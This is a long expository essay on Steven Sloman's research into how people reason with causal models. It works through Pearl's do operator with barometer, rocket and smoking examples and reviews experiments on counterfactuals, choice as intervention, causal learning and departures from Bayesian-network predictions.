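# Steven Sloman's research on causal models and what it implies for machine intelligence

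## What is a causal model, and what did Sloman claim about the mind?

Steven Sloman, a cognitive scientist who has taught at Brown University since 1992, studies how people reason, judge and decide. Much of his work concerns causal models. A causal model represents which things cause which, and people can use it to predict, explain and plan. In *Causal Models*, Sloman (2005) argued that people think with such models, and that a branch of mathematics then fairly new to psychology describes much of how they do it.

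The argument starts from the fact that people have to choose what to do, which requires some idea of what would change if they did one thing and not another. Knowing which things go together is not enough. Yellow fingers and lung cancer go together because smoking causes both, but scrubbing the stains off doesn't lower the risk of cancer. One heading in the book's opening chapter defines agency as "the ability to represent causal intervention". An intervention means setting something from outside the system it belongs to. On the same account, a person who imagines living in another city is intervening on a model of the world instead of on the world.

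In later chapters, Sloman applies the idea to reasoning, decision making, judgment, concepts, language and learning. In a review, *Causality and Statistical Learning*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2010) quotes one of the findings. People who learned that boxers cannot get most health insurance then thought it more likely that asbestos removers cannot get it either. Other people learned that boxers run an above-average risk of a neurological disorder, and they thought it *less* likely that asbestos removers do. Dangerous work costs insurers money, which explains the insurance fact for both jobs, while the obvious explanation of the disorder, blows to the head, applies only to boxing. Sloman and Hagmayer (2006), in *The causal psycho-logic of choice*, proposed that choosing is itself an intervention, and that people deliberate by trying out imaginary interventions on a simplified causal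 model.

### Seeing a barometer fall and making it fall

The mathematics of causal models came from outside psychology. In the 1980s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl began to draw causal knowledge as variables joined by arrows, and he set out the full framework in *Causality* (2000). Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines had published *Causation, Prediction, and Search* in 1993. In *Thinking About Action* (2005), an essay for the Institute for Cognitive Science's *Causality* workshop, Sloman credits Pearl with the notation for intervention and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines with a more general analysis of it. A causal Bayesian network combines a drawing of this kind with probabilities that specify how each variable depends on its direct causes.

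In a small example network, air pressure is low on 30% of days. Low pressure makes a barometer fall with probability 0.9, and the barometer falls with probability 0.1 on other days. Low pressure also causes a storm with probability 0.8, compared with 0.1 on other days. One arrow runs from pressure to the barometer and another from pressure to the storm, but no arrow joins the barometer and the storm.

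Suppose someone looks at the barometer and sees that it has fallen. In 1,000 days, 300 have low pressure, and the barometer falls on 270 of those. It also falls on 70 of the other 700, which makes 340 falls. Storms come on 216 of the 270 days and on 7 of the 70, so

P(storm | fall) = 223 / 340 = 0.66.

With no other information, the probability of a storm on a given day is 0.31. Seeing the barometer fall raises that probability because the fall is evidence of low pressure, whose probability rises from 0.30 to 0.79. Learning a variable's value without having set it is called observation.

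Now suppose someone opens the case and pushes the needle down. Pearl writes this as do(fall), and the do operator has two parts. It fixes the variable at the chosen value, and it deletes every arrow that leads into that variable. Sloman and Lagnado (2002), in *Counterfactual Undoing in Deterministic Causal Reasoning*, give the reason for the deletion: whoever sets a variable overrides its other causes, and so should infer nothing about them from its value. The probability of low pressure stays at 0.30, and

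P(storm | do(fall)) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31.

Sloman's own illustration is a blade of grass. A short blade suggests a dry season, unless somebody has just cut it.

Deleting one arrow and leaving the rest alone makes sense only if each arrow stands for a separate mechanism, which a person can override without changing the others. Experimenters also rely on mechanisms being separate in this way. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the US draft lottery as a real case of the do operator. The lottery broke the link between military service and the social background that normally influences who serves, so an economist could measure the effect of service itself.

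The sums above also used an assumption about what the barometer can tell anyone. On days of low pressure, storms come with probability 0.8 whether or not the needle has moved. Once one knows the pressure, the barometer adds nothing. The general rule is the Markov condition: given a variable's direct causes, the variable is independent of everything that is not its effect. The rule lets one write the probability of any combination of the three variables as a product,

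P(pressure, barometer, storm) = P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) × P(storm | pressure),

which takes five numbers to fill in where an arbitrary table of the eight combinations would take seven. The saving grows quickly with more variables. An intervention on the barometer simply strikes out the middle factor.

Two effects of one cause are related until we learn the cause, whereas two independent causes of one effect become related when we learn the effect. Suppose a car fails to start whenever the battery is flat or the tank is empty, and for no other reason, and that each fault is present on one morning in ten, independently of the other. The car fails on 19% of mornings, so when it fails, the probability of a flat battery rises from 0.10 to 0.10 / 0.19 = 0.53. If the driver then finds that the tank is empty, the probability of a flat battery drops back to 0.10. This drop, called explaining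 away, occurs because the empty tank is enough to account for the failure.

### What records of barometers and storms leave open

A hypothetical record keeper has never heard of air pressure and logs only the barometer and the weather. Over 1,000 days, the log shows 223 with both a fall and a storm, 117 with only a fall, 87 with only a storm and 573 with neither. The record keeper concludes that falling barometers cause storms and draws a single arrow from barometer to storm. This model has the probabilities P(fall) = 0.34, P(storm | fall) = 0.656 and P(storm | no fall) = 0.132. Multiplying the appropriate probabilities reproduces the frequencies of all four outcomes to three decimal places (for a fall and a storm, 0.34 × 0.656 = 0.223). The mistaken model therefore fits these records as well as the true one does.

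The two models differ in what they imply about actions. In the record keeper's model, no arrow leads into the barometer, so the do operator has no arrow to delete, and pushing the needle down is as good a sign of a storm as seeing it fall.

| Probability of a storm after... | Pressure causes both | Barometer causes storm |
|---|---|---|
| seeing a fall | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| seeing no fall | 0.13 | 0.13 |
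| forcing a fall | 0.31 | 0.66 |
| preventing a fall | 0.31 | 0.13 |

A longer log would not help, since the models give the same probability for every entry it could contain. Adding a column for air pressure would help somewhat, by showing that the barometer provides no further information about storms once the pressure is known. That is evidence against a direct arrow between them. But a chain in which the barometer lowers the pressure and the pressure brings the storm fits all three columns perfectly, and it also gives a 0.66 probability of a storm after someone forces the barometer down. Everyone rejects that chain because of something they know about barometers that is not in the log.

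A University of Edinburgh lecture makes the same point with a light switch, a circuit and a lamp. Their joint probabilities factor equally well from switch to lamp and from lamp to switch. The lecture adds that some researchers still hope to infer the causal direction from observations, because they think the true direction often has the simpler mathematical form, but this requires a range of further assumptions.

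Sloman's example in the book involves intelligence, social status and beer. If intelligence and status are related, but no longer related once one knows how much beer people drink, then beer drinking may cause both, or it may be the middle link of a causal chain running in either direction. Telling these apart takes common sense or an experiment. Gelman agrees that observation alone cannot in general settle causal structure, but he objects to treating the three structures as alternatives. Intelligence might affect drinking *and* drinking affect intelligence, and in social science hardly any influence is exactly zero, so the independences that the method needs are rare. The standard reply, which Ambuehl and colleagues describe, is to give each variable a date, so that today's drinking affects tomorrow's intelligence, which in turn affects later drinking. Gelman thinks this is often hard to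 do with observational data.

I think the objection is a good one against the book as advice to sociologists, but much weaker against the book as psychology. Gelman himself allows that either/or thinking might be a good model of how people characterize one another.

### If the barometer had not fallen

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Suppose the barometer at a remote station fell yesterday, and nobody was there to see whether a storm came. How likely would a storm have been if the needle had jammed? Pearl's method for answering this question has three steps.

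1. Update on what happened. The barometer did fall, so the probability that pressure was low is 0.794.
2. Intervene. Set the barometer to "no fall" and delete the arrow into it from pressure.
3. Predict from the altered model: 0.794 × 0.8 + 0.206 × 0.1 = 0.66.

The order of these steps matters because the fall is evidence about yesterday's pressure, and one has to use that evidence before deleting the arrow from pressure to the barometer. The other two figures are for a barometer that does not fall. Someone who jams the needle in advance, on a day they know nothing about, should expect a storm with probability 0.31, while someone who only sees that the needle has not moved should expect one with probability 0.13.

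If a storm did come yesterday, the answer to the counterfactual becomes 1, because the updating step covers chance factors as well as pressure, and the needle did not help cause the storm.

One could also reason that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure was probably normal, so there would probably have been no storm. This is backtracking, which means inferring from an imagined change that its causes must have been different too. The do operator rules out backtracking and requires undoing, which means imagining the event away while leaving its causes as they were. Sloman and Lagnado concede that "if it had not happened" does not state why the event did not happen, and that backtracking in response is not entirely unreasonable. Saying that somebody *prevented* the event removes the ambiguity.

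### From a rule of inference to a mental operation

So far the theory is normative. It specifies what a reasoner should infer from a causal model, whether or not people actually reason that way. Sloman and Lagnado proposed a psychological hypothesis, that the operator representing an experimenter's manipulation can also represent a mental one. On their account, when people wonder "if only...", they set a variable in their model of the situation, disconnect it from its usual causes, and work out what follows. If this is right, a person who imagines the needle jammed should not change their belief about the air pressure. Sloman and others later tested this prediction in experiments.

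In his 2005 essay, Sloman also argues that undoing should hold more strictly in imagination than in life. A real choice can have causes that the chooser is unaware of, and the choice is then evidence about those causes. But when a person only supposes that something is so, they have complete control over it. When a commenter at the workshop complained that one of his examples, a change in the Earth's gravity, made no physical sense without further details, Sloman answered that he had picked it because nobody could carry it out, so the intervention had to take place on a model.

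Ambuehl and colleagues respond to the objection to the proposal that people are notoriously bad with probabilities. They argue that the evidence for this mostly concerns how precisely people calibrate numbers within a model they have been given, whereas research on causal models is about which variables people connect, in which direction, and how they use those connections. People can know that jamming a barometer won't change the weather without calculating an exact probability. In *My New Book In 750 Words*, a short account of the book, Sloman notes that people depart from the formal theory in several ways. By 2015, in *Causality in Thought*, Sloman and Lagnado were calling the theory incomplete as an account of causal thinking.

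### Association, logic and mental models

The theory had competitors, and the barometer shows where each of them runs into trouble.

On an associative account, people learn how strongly one thing goes with another. A common measure is how much one event changes the probability of the other, and Woodward (2007) notes that this is close to philosophical theories that define causes as things that raise the probability of their effects. The difference is about 0.52 from barometer to storm (0.66 − 0.13, calculated before rounding) and 0.55 from storm to barometer. The association is strong in both directions, but moving the barometer's needle has no effect on the weather. Anne Reboul, a linguist and philosopher who took part in the same workshop, followed the psychologist Michael Waldmann in objecting that associative models describe cues and outcomes, either of which can be the cause.

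Even a more careful associationist, who holds the pressure constant, needs to know the direction of the arrows. At constant pressure, a storm is equally likely whether or not the barometer falls, which correctly suggests that moving the needle wouldn't bring storms. But the same would be true in an absurd chain where the barometer lowers the pressure and the pressure brings storms, and there moving the needle *would* bring them.

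The "if... then" of formal logic has a kind of direction. Suppose that low pressure always makes the barometer fall, and write this as "if the pressure is low, the barometer falls". If the barometer did not fall, it follows that the pressure is not low. That conclusion is right for someone who has looked at a working barometer but wrong for someone who has just jammed it, even though the premises are the same in both cases. Sloman and Lagnado say that theories of reasoning based on logic do not really make predictions about causal arguments. At best, "A causes B" can be read as the conditional "if A then B", and the predictions then depend on which premises a person drops when asked to suppose something that contradicts them.

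Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models is easy to confuse with Sloman's account of causal models because the names are so similar. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces both to the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea that people run small internal models of the world to see what their actions would do. Johnson-Laird developed the idea mainly to explain deduction, and his models represent the ways things could be if a statement is true. Sloman and Lagnado point out that a 2001 paper by Eugenia Goldvarg and Johnson-Laird interpreted causal claims the same way as conditionals. On that reading, "low pressure causes the barometer to fall" allows every combination except low pressure without a fall, but jamming the needle on a stormy day produces exactly that combination. *Causal reasoning*, a later summary of the theory adapted from Johnson-Laird and Khemlani (2017), also allows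 for models that unfold in time, like mental simulations. That brings the theory closer to Craik's idea, though a simulation still needs some rule for what to hold fixed when someone stops the needle.

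## Do people reason about actions and imagined alternatives as the theory predicts?

The first tests of undoing used problems with almost no content, so that people had little to go on except causal structure. Sloman and Lagnado gave students at the University of Texas a problem with four events and told them that no others mattered. In the problem, A causes B and C, B and C each cause D, and D definitely occurred. The students had to say whether D would still have occurred if B had not, and whether A would have occurred.

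By Pearl's three steps, the answer to both questions is yes. First, D occurred, so B or C must have occurred, and only A could have caused either one. A therefore occurred, and since A causes both B and C, they occurred too. The second step sets B to "did not occur" and deletes the arrow from A to B, so A stays as it was. In the third step, A still causes C, and C is enough to cause D, so D still occurs.

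Other students got the same problem with "if A then B" in place of "A causes B", and had to say whether A would be true if B were false. In logic, "if A then B" means that A must be false when B is false, so the answer should be no. Among the 238 students who took part, 79% of those given the causal wording said that A would still have occurred, compared with 36% of those given the if-then wording. For D, the figures were 80% and 57%.

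The difference was smaller in a story about a robot. A prism splits a beam of light in two, and each half can activate the robot by striking a solar panel. Participants judged whether the original beam would still have shone if one half had missed its panel. In the causal version 71% said yes, compared with 55% in the if-then version. Sloman and Lagnado suspect that many people read "if... then" causally when the story is plainly about physical causes.

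Another possible explanation for the gap is that the word "causes" makes people surer that A happened. To check, Sloman and Lagnado added a fifth event and stated that the first cause had occurred. They then ran the new problems again with a reason for the missing event, either that somebody steps in to prevent it or that a lead barrier blocks the beam.

| Percentage saying the cause would still have occurred | "Causes" wording | "If... then" wording |
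|---|---|---|
| Four events, letters only | 79% | 36% |
| Four events, robot | 71% | 55% |
| Five events, letters only | 74% | 50% |
| Five events, robot | 55% | 45% |
| Five events, letters only, with prevention | 80% | 67% |
| Five events, robot, with prevention | 75% | 67% |

The difference between the wordings remained for the letters but not reliably for the robot. These later groups had at most 20 people each, and the rise from adding prevention to the causal problems was too small to distinguish from chance.

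In a larger study of prevention, Sloman and Lagnado told 78 students at Brown that all rocketships have two components, A and B, and that A causes B to operate. When asked whether A would still operate if B "were not operating", 68% said yes. When the question instead said "were prevented from operating", 89% said yes. The same students answered the reverse question, whether B would operate without A, and almost nobody said yes (3% and 5%), so they had not simply treated the two components as unconnected.

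Suppose A causes B. People told that B was prevented might keep believing that A is running only because they are reluctant to revise beliefs about causes for any reason. Sloman and Lagnado addressed this in *Do We "do"?*, the fuller 2005 journal article, by comparing prevention with observation. About 80% of people gave the answer the theory predicts in each case. They thought A would still be running if somebody had prevented B from operating, but inferred that A was off if somebody had merely observed that B was not operating. This is the best evidence in the series, because someone who always revised their belief about the cause, or never did, would get one of the two questions wrong.

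### Giving up a fact or giving up a law

About a third of people in the rocketship study did infer something about A from B's absence. Lance Rips, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and his student Brian Edwards found conditions under which most people make this kind of inference.

They compared Pearl's method with a theory that the philosopher Eric Hiddleston published in 2005. In Pearl's method, undoing keeps the earlier facts and breaks a causal law, so A still happens but B doesn't, even though A always causes B. Hiddleston's minimal-network theory keeps the laws and changes the facts. A counterfactual is true if it holds in every world that obeys the causal laws and otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual one. In the four-event problem, only two worlds obey the laws, one where everything happens and one where nothing does. So on Hiddleston's theory, if B had not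 occurred, A, C and D would not have occurred either. The two theories disagree about D, which is an effect, as well as about A. If A only *usually* causes B, they disagree less, because the laws then allow A to happen without B, and Hiddleston's answer about A becomes "maybe".

Rips (2010), in *Two causal theories of counterfactual conditionals*, asked people about small mechanical devices and found that neither theory correctly predicted when they would backtrack, though Hiddleston's came somewhat closer. In a follow-up, *Inference and Explanation in Counterfactual Reasoning*, Rips and Edwards (2013) asked some people what would have happened if a component "had not operated" and others what would have happened if it "had failed". When the links always worked and the wording was "had not operated", nearly everyone said that components A and D would not have operated either. Sloman and Lagnado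 had found the opposite with the same causal structure.

*Explanations of Counterfactual Inferences*, a conference paper by Edwards and Rips (2012), reports the reasons people gave for their answers. In the first of two experiments, 32 students answered questions about eight devices with the four-event shape and explained their answers. When the students were asked to imagine that a component "had not operated", 65% of the explanations backtracked, as in "If B wasn't operating that would mean A wasn't working", compared with 32% when the component "had failed". A failure suggests that something inside the component broke, which gives no information about the parts upstream. When a link worked usually but not always, people blamed that link and assumed the earlier components were still working.

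In the second experiment, 32 new participants chose from a list of reasons why the component had not operated. Edwards and Rips classified 61% of the choices as fitting Hiddleston's theory and 21% as fitting Pearl's. That comparison makes backtracking look more common than it was. For the unreliable links, the reason they counted as fitting Hiddleston's theory was that A operated but the connection didn't work this time. Anyone who chose that reason thought A would still have operated, as undoing also predicts. Edwards and Rips point this out. The choices do count against the idea that people spontaneously imagine someone intervening from outside.

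These results are a problem for the bolder psychological hypothesis that people treat an ordinary "if only..." as an intervention without being told to. They don't contradict Pearl's rule for interventions, because "had not operated" is ambiguous in the way Sloman and Lagnado had already conceded.

### Which question comes first

In *Back on track* (2013), Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado noticed a difference in procedure that might explain why two laboratories got opposite answers from the same four events. Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about the effect D before the cause A. Rips and Edwards let people answer in any order, and people mostly started with A.

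The three researchers first repeated the Rips and Edwards study online with 40 people. The average answers to its 72 questions correlated at 0.92 with the originals, so the backtracking was not a chance result. For a device in which D needs both B and C, 24 of the 40 people backtracked from B, and 8 gave the answers that undoing predicts.

Next they gave each of 320 new people a single device and fixed the order of the questions.

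| Pattern of answers | Asked about A first (160 people) | Asked about D first (160 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking throughout | 36 | 15 |
| Undoing throughout | 42 | 68 |
| Neither | 82 | 77 |

Asking about D first cut backtracking by more than half. But even with A first, undoing was slightly more common than backtracking, so order alone can't explain why nearly everyone backtracked for Rips and Edwards. People in the rocketship study also answered the question about the cause first, and 68% still gave the undoing answer. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that a long series of devices, some with links that always work and some with links that usually do, encourages people to look for answers consistent with the whole diagram.

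The bottom row of the table is a difficulty for both theories, because about half of the people gave a set of answers that neither allows. Gerstenberg and colleagues' explanation is that people look at only part of the system at a time. When the question about D comes first, a person sees that C is enough to keep D going and answers yes, which commits them to C being on. They don't notice until they are asked about A that C is on, B is off, and A is supposed to cause both. Some then decide that B must have had a fault, others that C started by itself, and many say that A might or might not have operated. A person who is asked about A first has to deal with the inconsistency at once.

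### When a supposition needs explaining

People also backtrack selectively. *Causal Explanations in Counterfactual Reasoning* (Dehghani, Iliev and Kaufmann, 2009) uses a story in which a lifeboat is so full that a few more pounds could sink it. The captain searches for two missing people, a child and a cook, and finds both. They climb aboard and the boat sinks. When asked whether the captain would have found each of them if the boat had not sunk, people tended to say yes for the child and no for the cook.

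Under strict undoing, the answer to both questions is yes, since the boat's fate is an effect of the two rescues. Full backtracking would put both rescues in doubt. Dehghani and colleagues propose that people consider how surprising the supposition is, given everything else they know. If it isn't surprising, they reason by undoing. An overloaded boat that stays afloat is surprising, so they look for the smallest change that would explain it, and leaving out the cook lightens the boat more than leaving out the child. The proposal doesn't specify how surprising a supposition must be before people start this search, which makes it hard to test on a new story.

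Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp published a more exact compromise in full in 2015. It extends Pearl's method by pairing the actual world with an imagined twin. Both worlds contain hidden background factors, such as a draught that keeps smoke away from a smoke detector, and once these are set, nothing else is left to chance. The reasoner first works out what the factors probably were in the actual world. Each factor then keeps its actual value in the imagined world with some probability, called stability, and otherwise takes a new value at random. The reasoner treats the supposition as either an intervention or an observation, depending on what the question suggests.

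Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026), work through an example with bacon. Somebody cooks bacon on half of all mornings, the smoke sets off the detector two times in three, and something else sets it off on one morning in five. On a morning about which nothing else is known, a silent detector brings the probability of bacon down from 0.50 to 0.25. Now suppose that this morning there was bacon, the detector went off and the neighbours were annoyed. With stability at 0.5, the probability of bacon in the imagined morning starts at 0.75, halfway between certainty and the usual 0.50. The two kinds of supposition then give

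P(bacon | somebody had disabled the detector) = 0.75,

P(bacon | the detector had been seen to stay silent) = 0.39.

Prevention leaves the belief about bacon unchanged. Observation lowers it, though not as far as 0.25, because the reasoner still gives some weight to what actually happened. If stability were 1, both figures would be 1, and the reasoner would not backtrack to the bacon.

Rehder and colleagues compared Lucas and Kemp's model with several rivals, using 47 students who each made 56 judgments about the hormones of mice. A model that ignored what had actually happened to each mouse did worst, so most students were using the facts of the case and not just general probabilities. Lucas and Kemp's model did about as well as the best rival, a new model in which people reach the imagined world by taking a limited number of random steps away from the actual one. One of these two models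 fitted best for about 70% of the students, but no model predicted the full range of judgments. The counterfactual questions also asked only what would follow if a hormone "had been observed" to be different, so the study provides little evidence about prevention, where support for undoing is strongest.

### Choosing as an intervention

In everyday decisions, people usually know who is intervening. Sloman and Hagmayer's proposal that choosing is an intervention therefore predicts that people will see no point in an action that accompanies a good outcome without causing it.

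Hagmayer and Sloman, in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009), tested the theory's prediction about actions with a statistic about housework: of 100 men who do chores, 82 are in good health, compared with 32 of 100 who do not. The question was whether a man who wants to be healthier should start doing chores. Some people were told that chores cause good health, and others that chores and health share a cause.

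Suppose that half of all men do chores. If chores themselves account for the whole difference, taking them up raises a man's chance of good health from 0.32 to 0.82. If a shared cause accounts for it (say, a generally careful way of living), then choosing to do chores cuts the arrow from that cause to the chores. For a man about whom nothing else is known, the chance of good health is

0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.57

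whether he takes up the mop or not. The statistic is the same in both cases, and anyone who chose by the statistic alone would recommend chores in both. People's advice instead depended on the causal explanation, and they were readier to recommend chores when chores were the cause.

In two of the article's four experiments, people based their choices on causal structure rather than on how often actions and outcomes occur together. In the other two, people drew similar conclusions from a person's own choice and from an outside intervention. The backtracking problem is less of a concern for this evidence than for the counterfactual studies, because participants are asked whether the man should decide to do chores and don't have to guess why he started.

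Hagmayer and Sloman name self-deception as an exception. A man who knows that doing chores is only a sign of a healthy way of life might take them up anyway and feel reassured about his heart. Because he produced the sign himself, it is no longer evidence about his health, but he treats it as if he had merely observed it. In the theory's terms, he has failed to delete the arrow into his own action.

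### Learning by intervening

In the experiments so far, participants were given a causal structure and asked to use it. Intervention should also help people discover a causal structure, since correlations alone often fit several. Lagnado and Sloman tested this in *Learning Causal Structure* (2002) with 33 Brown students, who played engineers testing a rocket and chemists testing a perfume. In the rocket version, high temperature caused high pressure, and high pressure caused the launch. Each cause produced its effect 80% of the time, and neither effect occurred without its cause.

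In one task, the students only watched 50 tests. The temperature was high in 25 of them, the pressure was high in 20 of those 25, and the rocket launched in 16 of those 20. When the temperature was low, the pressure was always low and the rocket never launched. The students then chose among five diagrams and heavily favoured a wrong one, in which temperature and pressure are independent causes of the launch. That diagram does not fit the records, because independent causes should not be correlated, and high pressure never appeared without high temperature.

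The students also estimated how likely a launch was given high pressure, and how likely it was given both high pressure and high temperature. The pressure was high only when the temperature was high, so both questions concern the same 20 tests, and the answer to each is 0.8. Only 8 of the 33 students gave equal estimates.

In the other task, the students set either the temperature or the pressure themselves and then saw what happened to everything else, which is much more informative. Forcing the pressure up leaves the temperature high only half the time, as usual, so pressure does not cause temperature. Forcing the temperature down always brings low pressure. The right diagram was now the most common choice, and 19 of the 33 students gave equal estimates for the two launch questions. But their choices of diagram were still so spread out that they were not statistically distinguishable from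 guesses.

One error suggests that the students did not separate their own actions from what the system did by itself. Low temperature never produced high pressure, so the probability of high pressure at low temperature should have been zero. Their estimates were well above zero and close to how often they had seen the two together, which happened only when they had forced the pressure up. Lagnado and Sloman note that the students may have reported those frequencies without believing that low temperature led to high pressure, but the do operator still described their answers poorly.

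*The Advantage of Timely Intervention* (Lagnado and Sloman, 2004) reports four further studies of why intervening helps. Again, people who intervened chose the correct causal chain more often than people who observed. Interveners can get better data, since they can produce combinations of events that rarely arise naturally, but the second and third studies ruled out differences in information as the explanation.

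The fourth study supported a simpler explanation based on timing. When something changes just after a person acts, the action is the most likely cause. People can use this cue to infer the direction of a causal arrow without comparing probabilities. Timing may also explain the observers' mistake in 2002. They saw the temperature and pressure together, then clicked a button to find out whether the rocket had launched. That order fits two causes with one effect much better than it fits a chain.

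## What does the Bayesian-network account leave out of human causal thinking?

The disputes over undoing concern only how people imagine an event away. In their 2015 review, *Causality in Thought*, Sloman and Lagnado asked more broadly whether probabilistic relations can capture human causal inference or whether people represent something richer. They still considered causal Bayesian networks the best normative theory and a useful guide to building psychological theories. But they called the networks incomplete as an account of how people think, because people also rely on mechanisms, narratives and mental simulation.

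### When one effect is still evidence about another

Suppose low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. By the Markov condition, someone who knows that interest rates are low should learn nothing about the trade deficit from the level of savings. Bob Rehder, a psychologist at New York University, taught students causal links like these, and they thought a small deficit more likely when savings were high, even when they knew that interest rates were low. In *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025), he notes that more than a dozen studies have found violations of this kind.

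Park and Sloman (2013), in *Mechanistic beliefs determine adherence to the Markov property in causal reasoning*, traced many of the violations to people's beliefs about mechanisms. Johnson and Ahn (2017), in *Causal Mechanisms*, illustrate the result with smoking, which damages the lungs and also costs money. These effects have different mechanisms, and people who know that Lisa smokes give the same estimate of lung damage whether or not they hear that she is short of money. Smoking also damages blood vessels, by much the same process as it damages lungs. When people who already know that Lisa smokes hear that her blood vessels are damaged, they raise their estimate of her lung damage.

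In Park and Sloman's three experiments, which covered common causes and chains, violations were more frequent when the links shared a mechanism. The 2015 review says they occurred *only* then, which is a stronger claim than Park and Sloman's own summary makes.

The review's explanation is that people add something to the model that nobody mentioned, a factor that can disable the mechanism. Suppose that half of all smokers have some natural resistance to the damage. Each kind of damage has probability 0.1 in resistant smokers and 0.7 in the others, and the two kinds are independent within each group. For a smoker about whom nothing else is known,

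P(lung damage) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.40.

If her blood vessels are damaged, the probability that she is resistant falls from 0.5 to 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125, and

P(lung damage | vessel damage) = 0.125 × 0.1 + 0.875 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Someone who reasons this way obeys the Markov condition in a network with one more variable than the experimenter drew. Resistance to tissue damage does not affect the price of cigarettes, so the same person would see no link between Lisa's lungs and her bank balance.

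On Johnson and Ahn's account, people instead add the shared mechanism itself, so that smoking causes cell damage and cell damage causes both of the other effects. The two accounts differ when the common cause is absent. A factor that only blocks the effects of smoking provides no information about a non-smoker, but a non-smoker could have cell damage from another source. Rehder's students violated the Markov condition both when the common cause was present and when it was absent, and the disabling factor can't explain the violations when it was absent.

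In Rehder's own explanation, which doesn't involve mechanisms, people estimate a probability by calling to mind a few possible states of the system. They start with states that obviously fit the causal links, usually the ones where everything is present or everything is absent. Because they stop early, they give those states too much weight, and all the variables seem more strongly related than they should.

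This explanation predicts that the violations should disappear when X promotes two intermediate causes, one of which promotes Z while the other prevents it. No state then fits all four links, so people have no favoured place to start. Rehder tested 112 students. When all four links were positive, their estimates for one intermediate cause shifted by an average of 9.6 points on a 100-point scale depending on whether the other was present, even though they knew the state of X. When one of the links into Z was preventive, the average shift was about 2.5 points in size and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

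The altered link came after the two intermediate causes, and the descriptions of how X produces each of them stayed the same. So a hidden factor in those mechanisms doesn't obviously explain why the violations would vanish. Rehder's model doesn't take into account whether two links share a mechanism, so it doesn't explain Park and Sloman's result. Both processes probably operate. Mayrhofer and Waldmann found in *Agents and Causes* that the size of the violations also depends on which variable people see as the active one.

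### Predicting an effect and diagnosing a cause

A motivated coach may motivate a football team, but so may other things, such as a big match. Let *w* be the probability that the coach's motivation is enough by itself to motivate the team, and *a* the probability that something else does. If the two work independently,

P(motivated team | motivated coach) = w + a − wa.

If a motivated coach has a 0.7 chance of motivating the team (*w*), and other causes independently have a 0.5 chance of doing so (*a*), the probability that the team is motivated is 0.85. If the coach knows a complicated play that the team is unlikely to learn from anyone else, *w* may still be 0.7 but *a* only 0.1, and the probability that the team knows the play is 0.73. Other causes raise the probability of the effect given the cause, but they lower the probability of the cause given the effect, because they offer another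 explanation of the effect. If half of all coaches are motivated and half know the play, the probability that a motivated team has a motivated coach is 0.63, while the probability that a team that knows the play has a coach who knows it is 0.88.

In *Causal Asymmetry in Inductive Judgments*, Fernbach and Darlow (2009) asked 180 people about 40 cause-and-effect pairs of this kind. Some gave predictions or diagnoses, and others estimated the quantities needed to calculate them with the network. The diagnoses matched the network's values, but the predictions were too low, averaging 0.72 instead of 0.81, and *w* alone fit them better than the full formula did. People seemed to consider the cause in the question and forget that the effect could have other causes.

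Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman tested this more directly in *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* (2010). Some questions stated that no other causes were present, which should lower a prediction and raise a diagnosis. The participants were 265 mental health practitioners, who judged a case of depression and lethargy, and two groups of Brown students. One group of 75 students judged goals and the means of reaching them, and the other group of 63 judged cases like the coach and the team.

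| Average rating | Prediction, other causes possible | Prediction, other causes ruled out | Diagnosis, other causes possible | Diagnosis, other causes ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners (scale of 1 to 10) | 6.9 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Students, goals (0 to 100) | 59.2 | 58.8 | 54.7 | 83.3 |
| Students, coach and team (0 to 100) | 74.7 | 75.8 | 69.3 | 93.9 |

Ruling out other causes made no reliable difference to any of the predictions, but it raised the diagnoses in all three studies.

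That doesn't make people's diagnoses correct. If an effect has occurred and all but one of its possible causes have been ruled out, the remaining cause must be present, so the values in the last column should be at or near the top of each scale. The practitioners' average was well below that. In Rehder's work, too, explaining away was much weaker than the network requires.

Alternatively, people may have understood the prediction question differently. "How likely is a depressed patient to be lethargic?" could mean "How likely is depression to make her lethargic?", in which case ignoring other causes is correct. Fernbach and colleagues thought this unlikely but admitted that neglecting information is hard to distinguish from taking it to be irrelevant.

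In a later paper, *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* (2013), Fernbach and Rehder gave people a diagram of the causes and told them how strong the alternative causes were. People still neglected the alternatives, so failing to remember them can't be the whole reason people neglect them. Their judgments were close to correct when they knew for certain whether the other causes were present or absent. Fernbach and Rehder recommend keeping the Bayesian networks and adding the shortcuts people use to save effort.

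### Evidence that backfires

When people neglect other causes, evidence for an outcome can make them think it less likely. In a set of five experiments published in 2011, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman asked people about the coming 2010 elections to the US House of Representatives. Some first read that a Colorado newspaper had endorsed a Republican in a close race. According to NHPR's *Is Weak Evidence Better Than No Evidence?* (2013), these people rated the likelihood of a Republican takeover of the House at 56.3 out of 100, compared with 64.8 among people who had not read about the endorsement. Yet a separate group agreed that the endorsement was evidence for a takeover.

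In two of the experiments, people chose between $10 for certain and a gamble that paid $30 if the predicted event happened (Brown University, 2011). Those who had read the weak evidence were less likely to gamble on a Republican victory, and the same happened with a bet on whether milk would spoil after a 30-minute power cut. Sloman's explanation was that people thinking forward from a cause consider only that cause and its mechanism, but come up with better reasons of their own when they have no cause to start from.

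People can't have neglected their other reasons entirely, because one endorsement in Colorado could hardly by itself give the Republicans a 56% chance of taking the House.

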